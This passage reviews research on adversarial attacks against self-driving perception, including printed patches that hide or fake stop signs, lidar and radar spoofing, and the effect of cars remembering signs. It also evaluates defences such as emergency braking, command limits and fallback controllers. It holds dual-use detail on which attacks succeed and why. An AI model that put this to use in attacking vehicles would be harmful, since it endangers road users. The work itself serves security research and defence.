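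Some attacks deceive several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who used physical objects to disturb camera, lidar and radar and so evade checks that rely on redundancy. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited the fact that a box in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance. False lidar points anywhere along that direction agree with the camera, even though they put the object in the wrong place. Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create a phantom object in both the camera and lidar data.

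These attacks require specially made objects or signal equipment, so an attacker with only a printer couldn't carry them out. Fusion can therefore make it much harder to hide a vehicle, provided the lidar or radar can make the car brake even when the camera doesn't detect that vehicle. It is uncertain how much harder. Of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 proposed sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated.

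## Remembering a sign once seen, and what tests on commercial cars found

Lidar and radar can't read a stop sign, but a car can remember one that its camera read correctly a few seconds earlier. Some cars on sale already store signs this way, though probably not as a defence against attackers.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether published attacks work on production cars and came across this memory in the process. The tests used the cars' own cameras and software, whereas a 2023 study also led by Ningfei Wang had simulated braking distances from filmed signs.

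### Thirty combinations, two successes

The researchers tested four car models from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States, without naming them. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. Earlier attack studies had tested at most one car model.

The tests were black-box, with patterns built on publicly available substitute models. Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the sticker method RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and tested each combination of sign, attack, substitute model and car three times at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign while the driver still needed to react to it.

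Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. But for one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

Errors in reproducing the attacks can't explain the failures. On the models they were built on, the reproduced RP2 and FTE patterns succeeded about as often as the originals (60.5% versus 63.5% for RP2, and 98.7% versus 98.8% for FTE), and the reproduced SIB succeeded more often (84.5% versus 60.5%).

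However, three runs are very few. At 95% confidence, a pattern that failed three times could still hide the sign in up to 63% of passes, and one that succeeded three times might do so in as few as 37%. The low speed also made the test easier for the cars, because a camera takes about six times as many images per metre at 5 mph as at 50 km/h. This gives the software more chances to detect the sign, although successive images differ very little.

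Wang and colleagues also left out the redesigned attack from 2023, which hid signs over the distance where the car must start braking, because its designers had not shown in physical tests that it transfers between models. UC Irvine had announced both hiding and appearing attacks, but the tests on these four cars covered only hiding attacks.

### A sign stored until the car passes it

Once a sign had been in view for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they passed its position, even if that was a minute later. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The car stores the sign's type and location, and clears them only when the driver no longer has to react to the sign.

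An ordinary object tracker also keeps a sign in its record when the camera misses it, but only for a limited number of images or seconds. Apollo's limit of six misses in a row amounts to 0.3 seconds at 20 images a second. Wang and colleagues put the usual limit for trackers at under 3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in 3 seconds, so a tracker with a limit that long would already protect most of the approach. Spatial memory has a greater advantage in slow traffic. If a car sees a stop sign and then waits behind a lorry for a minute, any ordinary tracker will have dropped the sign, but spatial memory will still hold it.

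Spatial memory would have defeated the printed patch that Wu and colleagues tested on a private road, because the car would have stored the sign before coming within 12 m, where the patch began to work. In the CARLA tests by Romano Martinez and colleagues, spatial memory would not have helped the undefended car, because that car first detected the sign too late to stop.

The car makers' software is closed, so Wang and colleagues inferred the memory from how the cars behaved. A car presumably detects that it has passed a sign by estimating the sign's position and tracking its own movement. If it placed a sign 10 m closer than it was, it would clear the sign from its memory 10 m too early. This would matter little if the car only showed the sign on its dashboard, but a great deal if it braked by itself.

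### From single images to whole approaches

With this memory, the share of images in which an attack works is a poor measure of whether the car ends up with the right sign. Wang and colleagues therefore measure success over the car's whole approach. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when a detection could store the sign, while an appearing attack needs only one such moment, because the false sign then stays in memory.

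Suppose there are $n$ such moments and what happens at one does not affect the others. If $h_i$ is the chance that a hiding attack works at moment $i$, and $a_i$ the chance that an appearing attack does, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)$$

The table works this out for ten moments with the same chance at each.

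| Success at each moment | Hiding attack over the approach | Appearing attack over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 2.8% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at any given moment fails in about two approaches out of three, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time succeeds in about two out of three. Wang and colleagues prove that, with memory, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, and report that the gap in success rates can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. Five independent moments at a 50% success rate each are enough to produce a gap of that size.

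Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on the older measures succeeded at most 6.6% of the time on this one, even when the attacker knew the model's internals. One design feature that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to the success rate added only about 1. The table shows how that can happen, because raising the rate at each moment from 50% to 70% raises success over the approach only from 0.1% to 2.8%.

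The results also depend on how many detections a car needs before it stores a sign. If one is enough, every image gives the car another chance to store it. If the car needs four detections in a row, a pattern that hides the sign in 90% of images, independently, will keep it out of memory in more than 99% of approaches with 100 images. The same rule would block nearly all false signs that appear in only 10% of images. A manufacturer that requires more detections therefore makes false signs harder to plant but real signs easier to hide. In the tests, one second in view was enough for a sign to be stored, which could mean 20 or more images, and a shorter view might have worked too.

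### When the chances are not independent

On a real approach, errors in successive images tend to cluster. In the extreme case, an attack works either at all ten moments or at none. A hiding attack with a 90% rate then succeeds in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and an appearing attack with a 10% rate succeeds in 10% instead of 65%. Memory makes no difference in this case, because every image gives the same result.

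Most approaches probably fall between this extreme and full independence. Suppose a pattern hides the sign at 99% of moments on cloudy days and 81% on sunny ones, and half the days are cloudy. The average is still 90%, but the pattern now succeeds in 51% of approaches, because it succeeds in nearly every cloudy one. A matching false sign that works at 1% of moments on half the days and 19% on the rest would succeed in 49% of approaches.

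*The Translucent Patch* (2020) gives a clear example of a shared cause. Researchers put a red film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car's driver-assistance system failed to detect a stop sign. Because the film tinted every image in the same way, more images would not have given the car independent chances to detect the sign. A film on the camera is not a disguised object, but low sun on a glossy sign could have a similar effect.

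One result holds however the errors are related. A hiding attack can't succeed more often over the approach than it does at its weakest moment, and an appearing attack can't succeed less often than it does at its strongest:

$$P_{hide} \le \min_i h_i, \qquad P_{appear} \ge \max_i a_i$$

If a pattern hides a sign 99% of the time at every distance except 25 m, where it works 20% of the time, it can succeed in at most 20% of approaches. To raise that limit, an attacker has to improve the pattern at its weakest distance, whereas improving it at any distance raises the average success rate.

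### Memory or poor transfer

The results suggest that memory does not fully explain the 28 failed attacks. The car that lacked this memory for stop signs resisted every attack, while the car that was fooled by two combinations had it.

The simplest alternative explanation is poor transfer: the patterns may have had little effect on the detectors in these cars, so memory had nothing to correct. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence for this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They pasted false stop signs made with SIB into 1,000 varied pictures. The signs fooled YOLO v3, the detector they were designed for, in 98.6% of cases, but fooled seven other detectors in 0.5% to 20.4% of cases, averaging about 5%. These tests used single pictures, so memory played no part. They show how narrowly SIB fits one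 model, but because they used its appearing attack, they don't measure how well its hiding patterns transfer.

The two successes also fit this explanation. To keep a sign out of memory in three passes out of three, a pattern probably has to work at nearly every moment. That is far more often than the transfer rate below 20% in one of the original papers would suggest. That car's detector may use cues similar to those of the substitute model. An attacker can't easily predict such a match but can find one by trying patterns on a car of the same make and model.

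The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% doesn't show how much memory and loss of transfer each contributed. If a car remembers any sign it detects, a pattern that hides the sign at 51.6% of moments has to work every time, and with ten independent chances it would do so in only about 0.1% of approaches. Memory alone could therefore produce a larger drop than the one observed. Patterns that had no effect on the detector would also fail, even if the car had no memory. Testers could separate the two explanations by parking each car at several distances, uncovering the altered sign briefly and clearing the car's memory between trials.

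### A wall with nothing to remember

Video makers have also tested commercial cars. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes how Kyle Paul repeated a test by Mark Rober in March 2025. Rober's Tesla Model Y had driven through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Paul used a wall covered with a photograph of a road. His 2022 Model Y, running version 12.5.4.2 of Full Self-Driving, repeatedly failed to detect the wall in time, and he had to brake himself. According to Tesla North's *Tesla's FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025), the car's display showed no obstacle until the car was dangerously close to the wall.

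Memory could not have saved that car, because it had no early, correct detection to remember. A 2025 Cybertruck did much better, but under different conditions. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) points out that Paul's photograph was less convincing than Rober's wall and that the Cybertruck approached it in fading daylight, which made the wall stand out. The newer cameras, computer and software may all have helped, but a test with one wall can't separate their effects from that of the change in light.

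### False signs on two production cars

If memory helps false signs, appearing attacks should do better on commercial cars than hiding attacks did. Ma and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind the tests on the four cars, tried this with an attack called DiffSign. It uses a diffusion model that produces pictures from written descriptions. The attacker describes a stop sign but replaces the word "STOP" with something else, such as a painted ghost. The software then adjusts the picture to reduce a combined error:

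$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

Here $L_d$ is large when the detector's confidence in the target sign is too low, $L_s$ is large when the picture does not match the description of the ghost, and $\lambda$ balances the two. When the researchers removed $L_d$, the attack's success rate on stop signs fell to 0.9%. Without $L_s$, the rate was 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared, so people could read the result as a real sign.

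The researchers built the patterns using YOLO v5 and printed them as posters 60 cm square. They tested a false 5 km/h speed limit on two production cars from leading brands and a false "Children Crossing" sign on one of them. They drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster in front of the car or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of runs.

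This contrasts sharply with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the tests used different cars and signs and DiffSign also transfers much better than the older patterns. In the test with 1,000 pictures, DiffSign succeeded in 42% to 100% of cases on eight detectors, averaging 82.7%. Testing an older appearing attack on the same two cars would have helped to show how much of the success came from memory.

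Memory could matter most at night. When filmed from up to 30 m away after dark, the false stop sign fooled YOLO v5 in 47.8% of images, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. If a system had ten independent chances to detect the sign at the nighttime rate, the false sign would still enter its memory in more than 99% of approaches. Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack's success rate could reach 100% at night on a system with memory, but they did not test the false stop sign on either car.

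A symbol on the dashboard also doesn't show that the car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in the CARLA simulator, where the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Signs made with SIB and another older method caused no stops. SIB's signs became detectable only about 15 m away, which left little time to react. The car can remember a false sign only after detecting it, so memory doesn't make detection happen any earlier.

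The posters were not perfectly disguised. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. Drivers might still ignore such a poster, since roadside advertising is often odd, but some could mistake it for a stop sign and stop.

A false sign can fool a car without containing an attack pattern. Jason Carr, an Arizona resident, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped. They moved on when he walked away or hid the shirt, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records unnecessary stops but no actual harm.

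The taxis evidently did not store the shirt as a permanent sign they still had to obey. That may be deliberate, because a car should wait for a crossing guard with a hand-held stop sign and drive on once the guard lowers it. Moving signs are generally hard for spatial memory to handle. Lorries in France carry round stickers showing their own speed limits, and a car that stored one as a roadside sign would keep the wrong limit after the lorry had gone.

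### Keeping false signs out of memory

Masking a false sign before the car stores it may also mask genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tested three of the defences that find and mask patches. With NutNet, which had the best average score in tests on detecting people, the DiffSign attack succeeded 44% of the time, but the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. With SAC, the attack succeeded 58% of the time.

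Reading the words on the sign is more promising. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from their description of a stop sign, only 19% of people recognised the pictures as stop signs, but the detector still did so in 82% of cases. If the car stored a stop sign only after reading "STOP", an attacker would have to include something close to the word, and people would be more likely to notice. However, the text would not have to be legible to people. ContraNet, a defence that compares a picture's meaning with its label, caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed some that contained distorted text. A strict reading rule would also make it easier to hide a real sign, since a sticker over two letters might be enough to stop the car from storing it.

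Cars can also check a sign against a shared map. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that Mobileye, Intel's self-driving subsidiary, collects road information from many vehicles. If a sign seems new and other cars, including those with human drivers, have not followed it, the system gives it less weight. A false 5 km/h sign on a motorway should fail this check quickly, because other drivers would not slow to that speed.

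The check is weaker for the first few cars to pass, and for signs that drivers often ignore. If a council lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h and most drivers keep driving at 50, the real sign will look much like a false one. Automated cars that all use the same detector could also confirm each other's mistake by slowing for the same poster. Ismail gives no test results for the map, so its effectiveness against printed false signs is unknown.

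## Braking, warnings and the driver as defences

A fooled model causes harm only if the car acts on its output. Several ordinary safeguards can prevent that harm without correcting the model or recognising an attack. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car shortly before a collision, and forward-collision warning sounds earlier so that the driver can brake first. Software can block commands outside a permitted range. The driver or a second controller can also take over.

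These defences need correct information from a source other than the fooled model, a safe action to take, and enough time to take it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested them separately and together on OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*.

### A false distance and a false bend

The tests ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car cruises at 50 mph (80 km/h) and catches up with a slower vehicle that starts 60 or 230 m ahead. In four of the six scenarios, that vehicle holds 30 mph, speeds up, slows down or brakes suddenly to a stop. In the other two, a vehicle cuts in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changes lane.

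The researchers simulated the attacks by altering the network's output, using amounts taken from earlier attacks, rather than placing a printed pattern in the simulated scene. To imitate a patch on the vehicle ahead, they added 10 m to its predicted distance once it was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m. To imitate a patch on the road, they changed the car's planned path, turning the steering by up to 10 degrees. A third attack combined the two. They repeated each attack ten times from each starting distance, for a total of 120 drives per attack and 360 for each set of defences.

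Because every attack takes effect, this test isolates how well the defences work, but it can't show how often a printed pattern would work. The distance errors come from *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which the attacker kept altering the live camera feed as the car drove. A fixed print would probably cause smaller errors.

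With no defence, the car crashed or left its lane in all 360 attacked drives. The table shows the percentage of accidents each defence prevented. The limits on commands block acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s².

| Defence | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Driver, limits and AEB on the fooled camera | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
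| Driver, limits and AEB with its own sensor | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| AEB on the fooled camera | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Learned backup controller | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 drives without an attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. There were no accidents under the false distance attack when AEB had its own sensor, so AEB must also have prevented some crashes that OpenPilot would have had without the attack.

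### Thirty-eight metres too far

AEB works from the time to collision, which is the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed $v_{rel}$ at which the gap is closing. It compares this with three limits that depend on the car's own speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$t = \frac{d}{v_{rel}}, \qquad t_{90} = \frac{v}{3.8}, \qquad t_{95} = \frac{v}{5.8}, \qquad t_{100} = \frac{v}{9.8}$$

The car brakes at 90% of full force below the first limit, 95% below the second and 100% below the third. At 50 mph (22.4 m/s), these limits are 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds.

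Suppose a vehicle doing 30 mph cuts in 20 m ahead. The gap closes at 20 mph (8.9 m/s), so the time to collision is 2.2 seconds and AEB brakes fully. If the attack adds 38 m to the estimated distance, the software calculates 58/8.9, or 6.5 seconds, and AEB does nothing.

The warning might still sound, because its limit allows for the driver's reaction time. Zhou and colleagues set this limit at 2.5 seconds plus $v/4.5$, which is 7.5 seconds here. But a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can't prevent a collision that is 2.2 seconds away.

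On a longer approach, AEB may still prevent a crash even when it relies on the fooled camera. The attack adds only 10 m to the estimated distance until the vehicle is within 25 m, so a car still closing at 20 mph would start to brake with about 43 m to go. This may be how AEB on the fooled camera prevented 19% of the accidents. In the other drives, the car may have closed in too slowly to reach the braking limit before the larger errors began.

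The attack also makes the vehicle ahead seem to jump 23 m further away as the true gap shrinks past 20 m. No real vehicle moves like that, so a simple check on successive distance estimates might detect the attack. An attacker could respond by making the error grow more smoothly.

### What a correct distance guarantees

The perfect score for AEB with its own sensor follows almost directly from its limits. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, a car braking at $a$ needs a gap of $v_{rel}^2/(2a)$ to avoid hitting it. Full braking begins at a gap of $v_{rel}v/9.8$, so, ignoring delays, the car brakes in time if

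$$\frac{v_{rel}^2}{2a} < \frac{v_{rel}\,v}{9.8} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > 4.9\,\frac{v_{rel}}{v}$$

The gap can't close faster than the car's own speed unless the other vehicle is coming towards it. Brakes that can slow the car at more than 4.9 m/s² are therefore always strong enough, and in the example 2 m/s² would be enough. The simulation gave AEB the correct distance, so the 100% figure mainly confirms that a car with that information and early braking doesn't hit the vehicle ahead. On a real car, radar or lidar would be more likely to provide the correct distance than a second camera, which would photograph the same patch.

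Zhou and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later study, had found AEB less effective. In their CARLA tests, the car approached at 60 mph, protected by an alert simulated driver, command limits and AEB that used a second camera the attack didn't affect. These defences prevented only 51.3% of 1,000 collisions, although AEB activated every time. The researchers explain that the gap closed gradually, which delayed AEB until too little time was left. But the inequality holds whether the gap closes slowly or quickly, so slow brakes, other delays or poor readings from the second camera probably contributed.

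They also tested a real Lexus running OpenPilot with its cruising speed set to 28 mph. The Lexus drove towards a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph on the back, and hit it despite an active AEB system. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

AEB in the OpenPilot simulation also brakes very early. At 50 mph, the car brakes at 90% when a stationary vehicle is 131 m ahead, or when one travelling 20 mph slower is 53 m ahead. Many drivers would only ease off the accelerator at those distances. Chen and colleagues report no attack-free drives with AEB switched on, so it is unclear how often the system would brake needlessly.

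These defences work less well on ice. When the researchers cut road friction by three-quarters, a driver with command limits and AEB that relied on the fooled camera prevented 18% of the false-steering accidents, down from 47%, and 43% of the false-distance accidents, down from 51%. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy for aircraft that checks in real time what the controls can achieve instead of assuming a fixed value. Similarly, a car that measured its grip could brake earlier on ice.

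Many cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it may share a camera with the driving software. Some cars lose AEB when the owner installs OpenPilot. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a US standard sets performance requirements AEB must meet by September 2029, though litigation and a government freeze have left the standard's future uncertain. Performance requirements don't by themselves ensure that AEB has its own sensor.

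### Commands that look harmless

Command limits did little against false distances, raising the driver's prevention rate from 40% to 45%, a difference of six drives. An attack can cause a crash without any extreme command. For example, a car that starts at the same speed as the vehicle 20 m ahead and accelerates at the permitted 2 m/s² will hit it in 4.5 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested this weakness by writing false acceleration commands into the car's software, keeping each one within the command limits. With these limits and an alert driver but no automatic emergency braking, 81.9% of the attacks caused a collision.

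Limits on braking could be more useful against false objects and signs, where the danger is braking too hard. If two cars are travelling at 50 mph and the one in front brakes without reason, the driver behind might take 2.5 seconds to react and then brake fully. The second car needs a gap of 56 m to avoid a collision if the first brakes at 9.8 m/s², but only 17 m if the first is limited to 3.5 m/s².

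The same braking limit would be dangerous in a real emergency, because stopping from 50 mph would take 71 m instead of about 25 m. Engineers could let only automatic emergency braking (AEB) exceed the limit, provided AEB has its own sensor. A false stop sign would then cause only moderate braking, while a solid obstacle could still trigger full braking. The car could still brake fully for no reason if the false object appeared in AEB's own sensor data.

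### Two and a half seconds

The simulated driver brakes in response to a warning, unexpected acceleration or a gap shorter than a car's length, and steers back if the car gets too close to a lane line. The standard reaction time is 2.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with the driver as the only defence and with other reaction times. The table shows the percentage of accidents prevented.

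| Reaction time | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 s | 55.0 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| 2.0 s | 55.0 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 2.5 s | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| 3.0 s | 43.3 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| 3.5 s | 41.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |

Slower drivers sometimes did slightly better, for example at 3.0 seconds than at 2.5. These differences are only four or five drives out of 120, so they could easily be chance. The fall from 77.5% to 48.3% under false steering is much less likely to be chance.

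There is little time to correct a steering error before the car leaves its lane. If the 10 degrees are measured at the steering wheel, the steering ratio is 15 to 1 and the axles are 2.7 m apart, the car turns with a radius of about 230 m. At 50 mph, starting in the middle of a straight lane with 0.9 m to spare on each side, it would reach the lane line in 0.9 seconds and would have moved nearly 7 m sideways after 2.5 seconds.

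The simulated driver may react more reliably than real ones because it never looks away from the road or misses a warning. But 2.5 seconds may be too slow for some events. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) says people typically brake hard within 1.5 seconds of a sudden unintended acceleration. Drivers have less to notice when a car fails to slow down.

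AEB also appears to help with false steering, preventing about 40% of those accidents on its own. In these cases the attacked car also sped towards the vehicle ahead, so AEB stopped it before it left the lane. All six scenarios have a vehicle in front. On an empty road, the car could leave its lane without triggering AEB.

### When two safety functions disagree

Under both attacks together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with command limits and AEB prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to AEB overriding the driver in their simulation. AEB can only brake, and a car that is leaving its lane while closing on another vehicle may need steering more than braking.

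Their own results leave room for doubt. The driver's prevention rate had already fallen to 38% with command limits and no AEB, and adding AEB raised it again. The researchers never ran the driver and AEB together without the limits, so the effect of AEB on an otherwise unassisted driver is unknown. When the limits were added to the driver, lane departures rose from 22.5% to 54.2% of drives and accounted for nearly all the extra accidents. Perhaps the limits interfered with the driver's steering, but under false steering alone they lowered prevention by only 2.5 percentage points. Strangely, the driver did better against two attacks at once than against either one alone.

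Whether such a conflict arises depends on what the override covers. In most cars on sale, AEB applies the brakes but leaves the steering to the driver. Engineers could likewise set separate priorities for braking and steering. Some conflict would remain, because tyres braking at their limit have little grip left for turning.

### Stopping for nothing

Needless braking injures people even without an attacker. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles after an investigation into unexpected braking, which had led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. According to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, one trigger was a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind, when braking is especially dangerous. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking has also injured test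 drivers inside Waymo and Zoox cars, and that some needed months off work.

An attacker could cause such stops deliberately. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a false sign in a printed advertisement before it leaves the printing house. In *PHANTOM* (2025), distorted art on the road looks like a vehicle to the camera. A connected car that brakes for it also sends emergency messages to vehicles within about 300 m, so they may brake too.

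AEB with its own sensor can't prevent these stops, because it can only add braking, not cancel it. A driver may react too late to prevent them. The simulated driver in the CARLA tests releases the brake 2.5 seconds after needless hard braking begins, but a car braking fully from 50 mph stops in 2.3 seconds.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested how automatic emergency braking (AEB) responds to false data by inserting false objects into the list it received from simulated lidar software. On the highway, these objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the object had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Without false data, AEB braked only for real hazards, and the car had no collisions in 720 runs across all scenarios.

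Requiring the system to detect an object for 0.3 seconds before braking would remove most of those false stops, but the car would also brake later for real obstacles. The AEB system in that study brakes at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. At 50 mph, that is 26.8 m from a stationary vehicle, barely more than the 25.5 m the car needs to stop under full braking. If it waited another 0.3 seconds, it would hit the vehicle at about 37 km/h. The rule would also help less against a printed false object, which may stay in view for several seconds.

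When the real vehicle ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs, because AEB treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Making AEB wait before braking for every new object could delay braking further, unless the software remembered the vehicle during the gap.

The risk of false stops can also lead companies to switch AEB off. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its software detected the need to brake hard 1.3 seconds before impact. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in AEB in autonomous mode to reduce "erratic behavior", Fortune (2018) reported. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, though the system wasn't designed to alert the operator.

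### Handing over to a second controller

A second controller can steer as well as brake, so it could in principle deal with a car that is leaving its lane. Chen and colleagues built one from a small recurrent network that predicts the right throttle and steering from the previous 0.2 seconds of driving. The software compares its output with OpenPilot's 100 times a second and keeps a running total of the disagreement:

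$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + \delta_t - b)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the current disagreement and $b$ is an allowance for normal differences. When $S$ passes a threshold, the second controller takes over. It hands back control once the disagreement falls below $b$.

This second controller prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents, even though it received correct sensor data throughout. Under the false distance attack, it avoided nearly all forward collisions but left the lane in 66% of drives, compared with 17.5% when the car had no defence. The data was of limited use because the controller could not drive well enough. It was a basic model built for comparison, so a better-trained one might do much better.

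Hand-written rules have a similar problem. In two sets of tests in *ROSE-Drive* (2026), replacing a learned driving model with a rule-based planner lowered the driving score from 90 to 74 and from 79 to 67, even though both versions had a safety filter. A car that switches to such a planner at every alarm would therefore drive worse much of the time. Using the fallback only to stop the car is a simpler task, but then every false alarm causes a stop.

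Many designs leave the learned model in charge and change its output only when necessary. SafetyNet, described in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), alters a planned path if it breaks a traffic rule, is physically impossible or is likely to cause a collision. Such rules help against a fooled model only if the information they use is correct. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) corrects a driving model's final commands, but it relies on scene signals from the same model. If a print removes a vehicle from those signals, the rule against hitting it won't apply.

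*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a perception path with no AI, which fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. A monitor switches to this path when a scene seems unlike those covered during development. The monitor is the weak point because it may not detect anything unusual about a van with a naturalistic patch. Running the simpler path all the time would avoid this problem, but engineers would then need a rule for resolving disagreements between the two paths.

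In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proved when a monitor can resolve such disagreements in mobile networks where a learned controller runs alongside a verified fallback. If an attacker can falsify any $q$ measurement channels and there is no measurement noise, the monitor can keep the system safe without interrupting harmless behaviour only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be worked out after removing any $2q$ channels.

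If a car has three separate distance sensors and an attacker can falsify one, $q$ is 1. Removing any two still leaves a distance, so the condition holds, and in practice the two accurate sensors outvote the false one. If the car has only a camera and a radar, removing two leaves no distance. When the camera shows a clear road and the radar shows a vehicle, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong, however much computing it does, so it must risk either a crash or a needless stop.

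The condition is easier to meet if engineers know which channels the attacker can reach. If the attacker has only a printer and the radar can measure distance without the camera, the monitor can rely on the radar however badly the camera fails. This is the strongest argument for giving automatic emergency braking (AEB) its own radar or lidar.

The second controller must also take over early enough. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a planner may lack time to find a safe path even after a monitor detects the failure. In the steering example, the car reaches the lane line in 0.9 seconds, so a monitor that needs half a second to raise an alarm uses more than half the available time.

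Some failures don't involve an imminent collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested faulty high-level commands in a highway simulator and found that ordinary safety filters missed them, because a car can drive safely while making its destination unreachable. Such filters could also miss the screen attack by Sun and colleagues, which sent cars to the wrong destination without making them break traffic rules.

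### Without a driver

The driver was the best defence against false steering in the OpenPilot tests. Without a driver, the best result was 41%, from AEB, and it depended on having a vehicle ahead. A robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map has other ways to find its lane, so these figures don't predict how it would perform.

Passengers may not be able to help either. The US Department of Transportation has proposed letting automated vehicles go without a brake pedal (Hawkins, 2026, *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*). The car must then choose a safe action by itself. Stopping isn't always safe, because a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. To reach the hard shoulder, it would need to know where its own lane ends and whether the next one is clear, which is difficult if a patch on the road has corrupted its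 only source of lane positions.

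## Which defences carry over to drones, robots and other machines

Disguised objects can mislead any machine that steers by camera. Romano Martinez and colleagues write that their attack and two defences also apply to other cyber-physical systems (machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world) that are trained end to end, meaning as a whole. Their experiments don't test this claim. They used only a simulated car, which joined an object detector to a separate braking rule and so wasn't trained as a whole.

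Adjusted braking would be hard to apply even to a car driven by an end-to-end model. The rule needs the height of a box around the sign, and such a model may not produce one. Engineers could add a separate detector to supply the boxes, but the braking would then depend on that detector, whatever the driving model did.

### What each defence relies on

A defence can carry over to another machine only if that machine provides what the defence relies on.

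| Defence | What it relies on | Where this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Braking by box height | A labelled box, an object of known height, a safe stop | A robot arm whose model outputs only movements |
| Checking boxes over time | Boxes, and objects that move in typical ways | The same robot arm |
| Second camera | A view in which the pattern fails | A machine whose cameras see the print from nearly the same angle |
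| Masking | Enough of the scene left to act on | A drone following someone behind a patterned umbrella |
| Retraining | Access to the model, and examples of attacks | A product with closed software, except for its maker |
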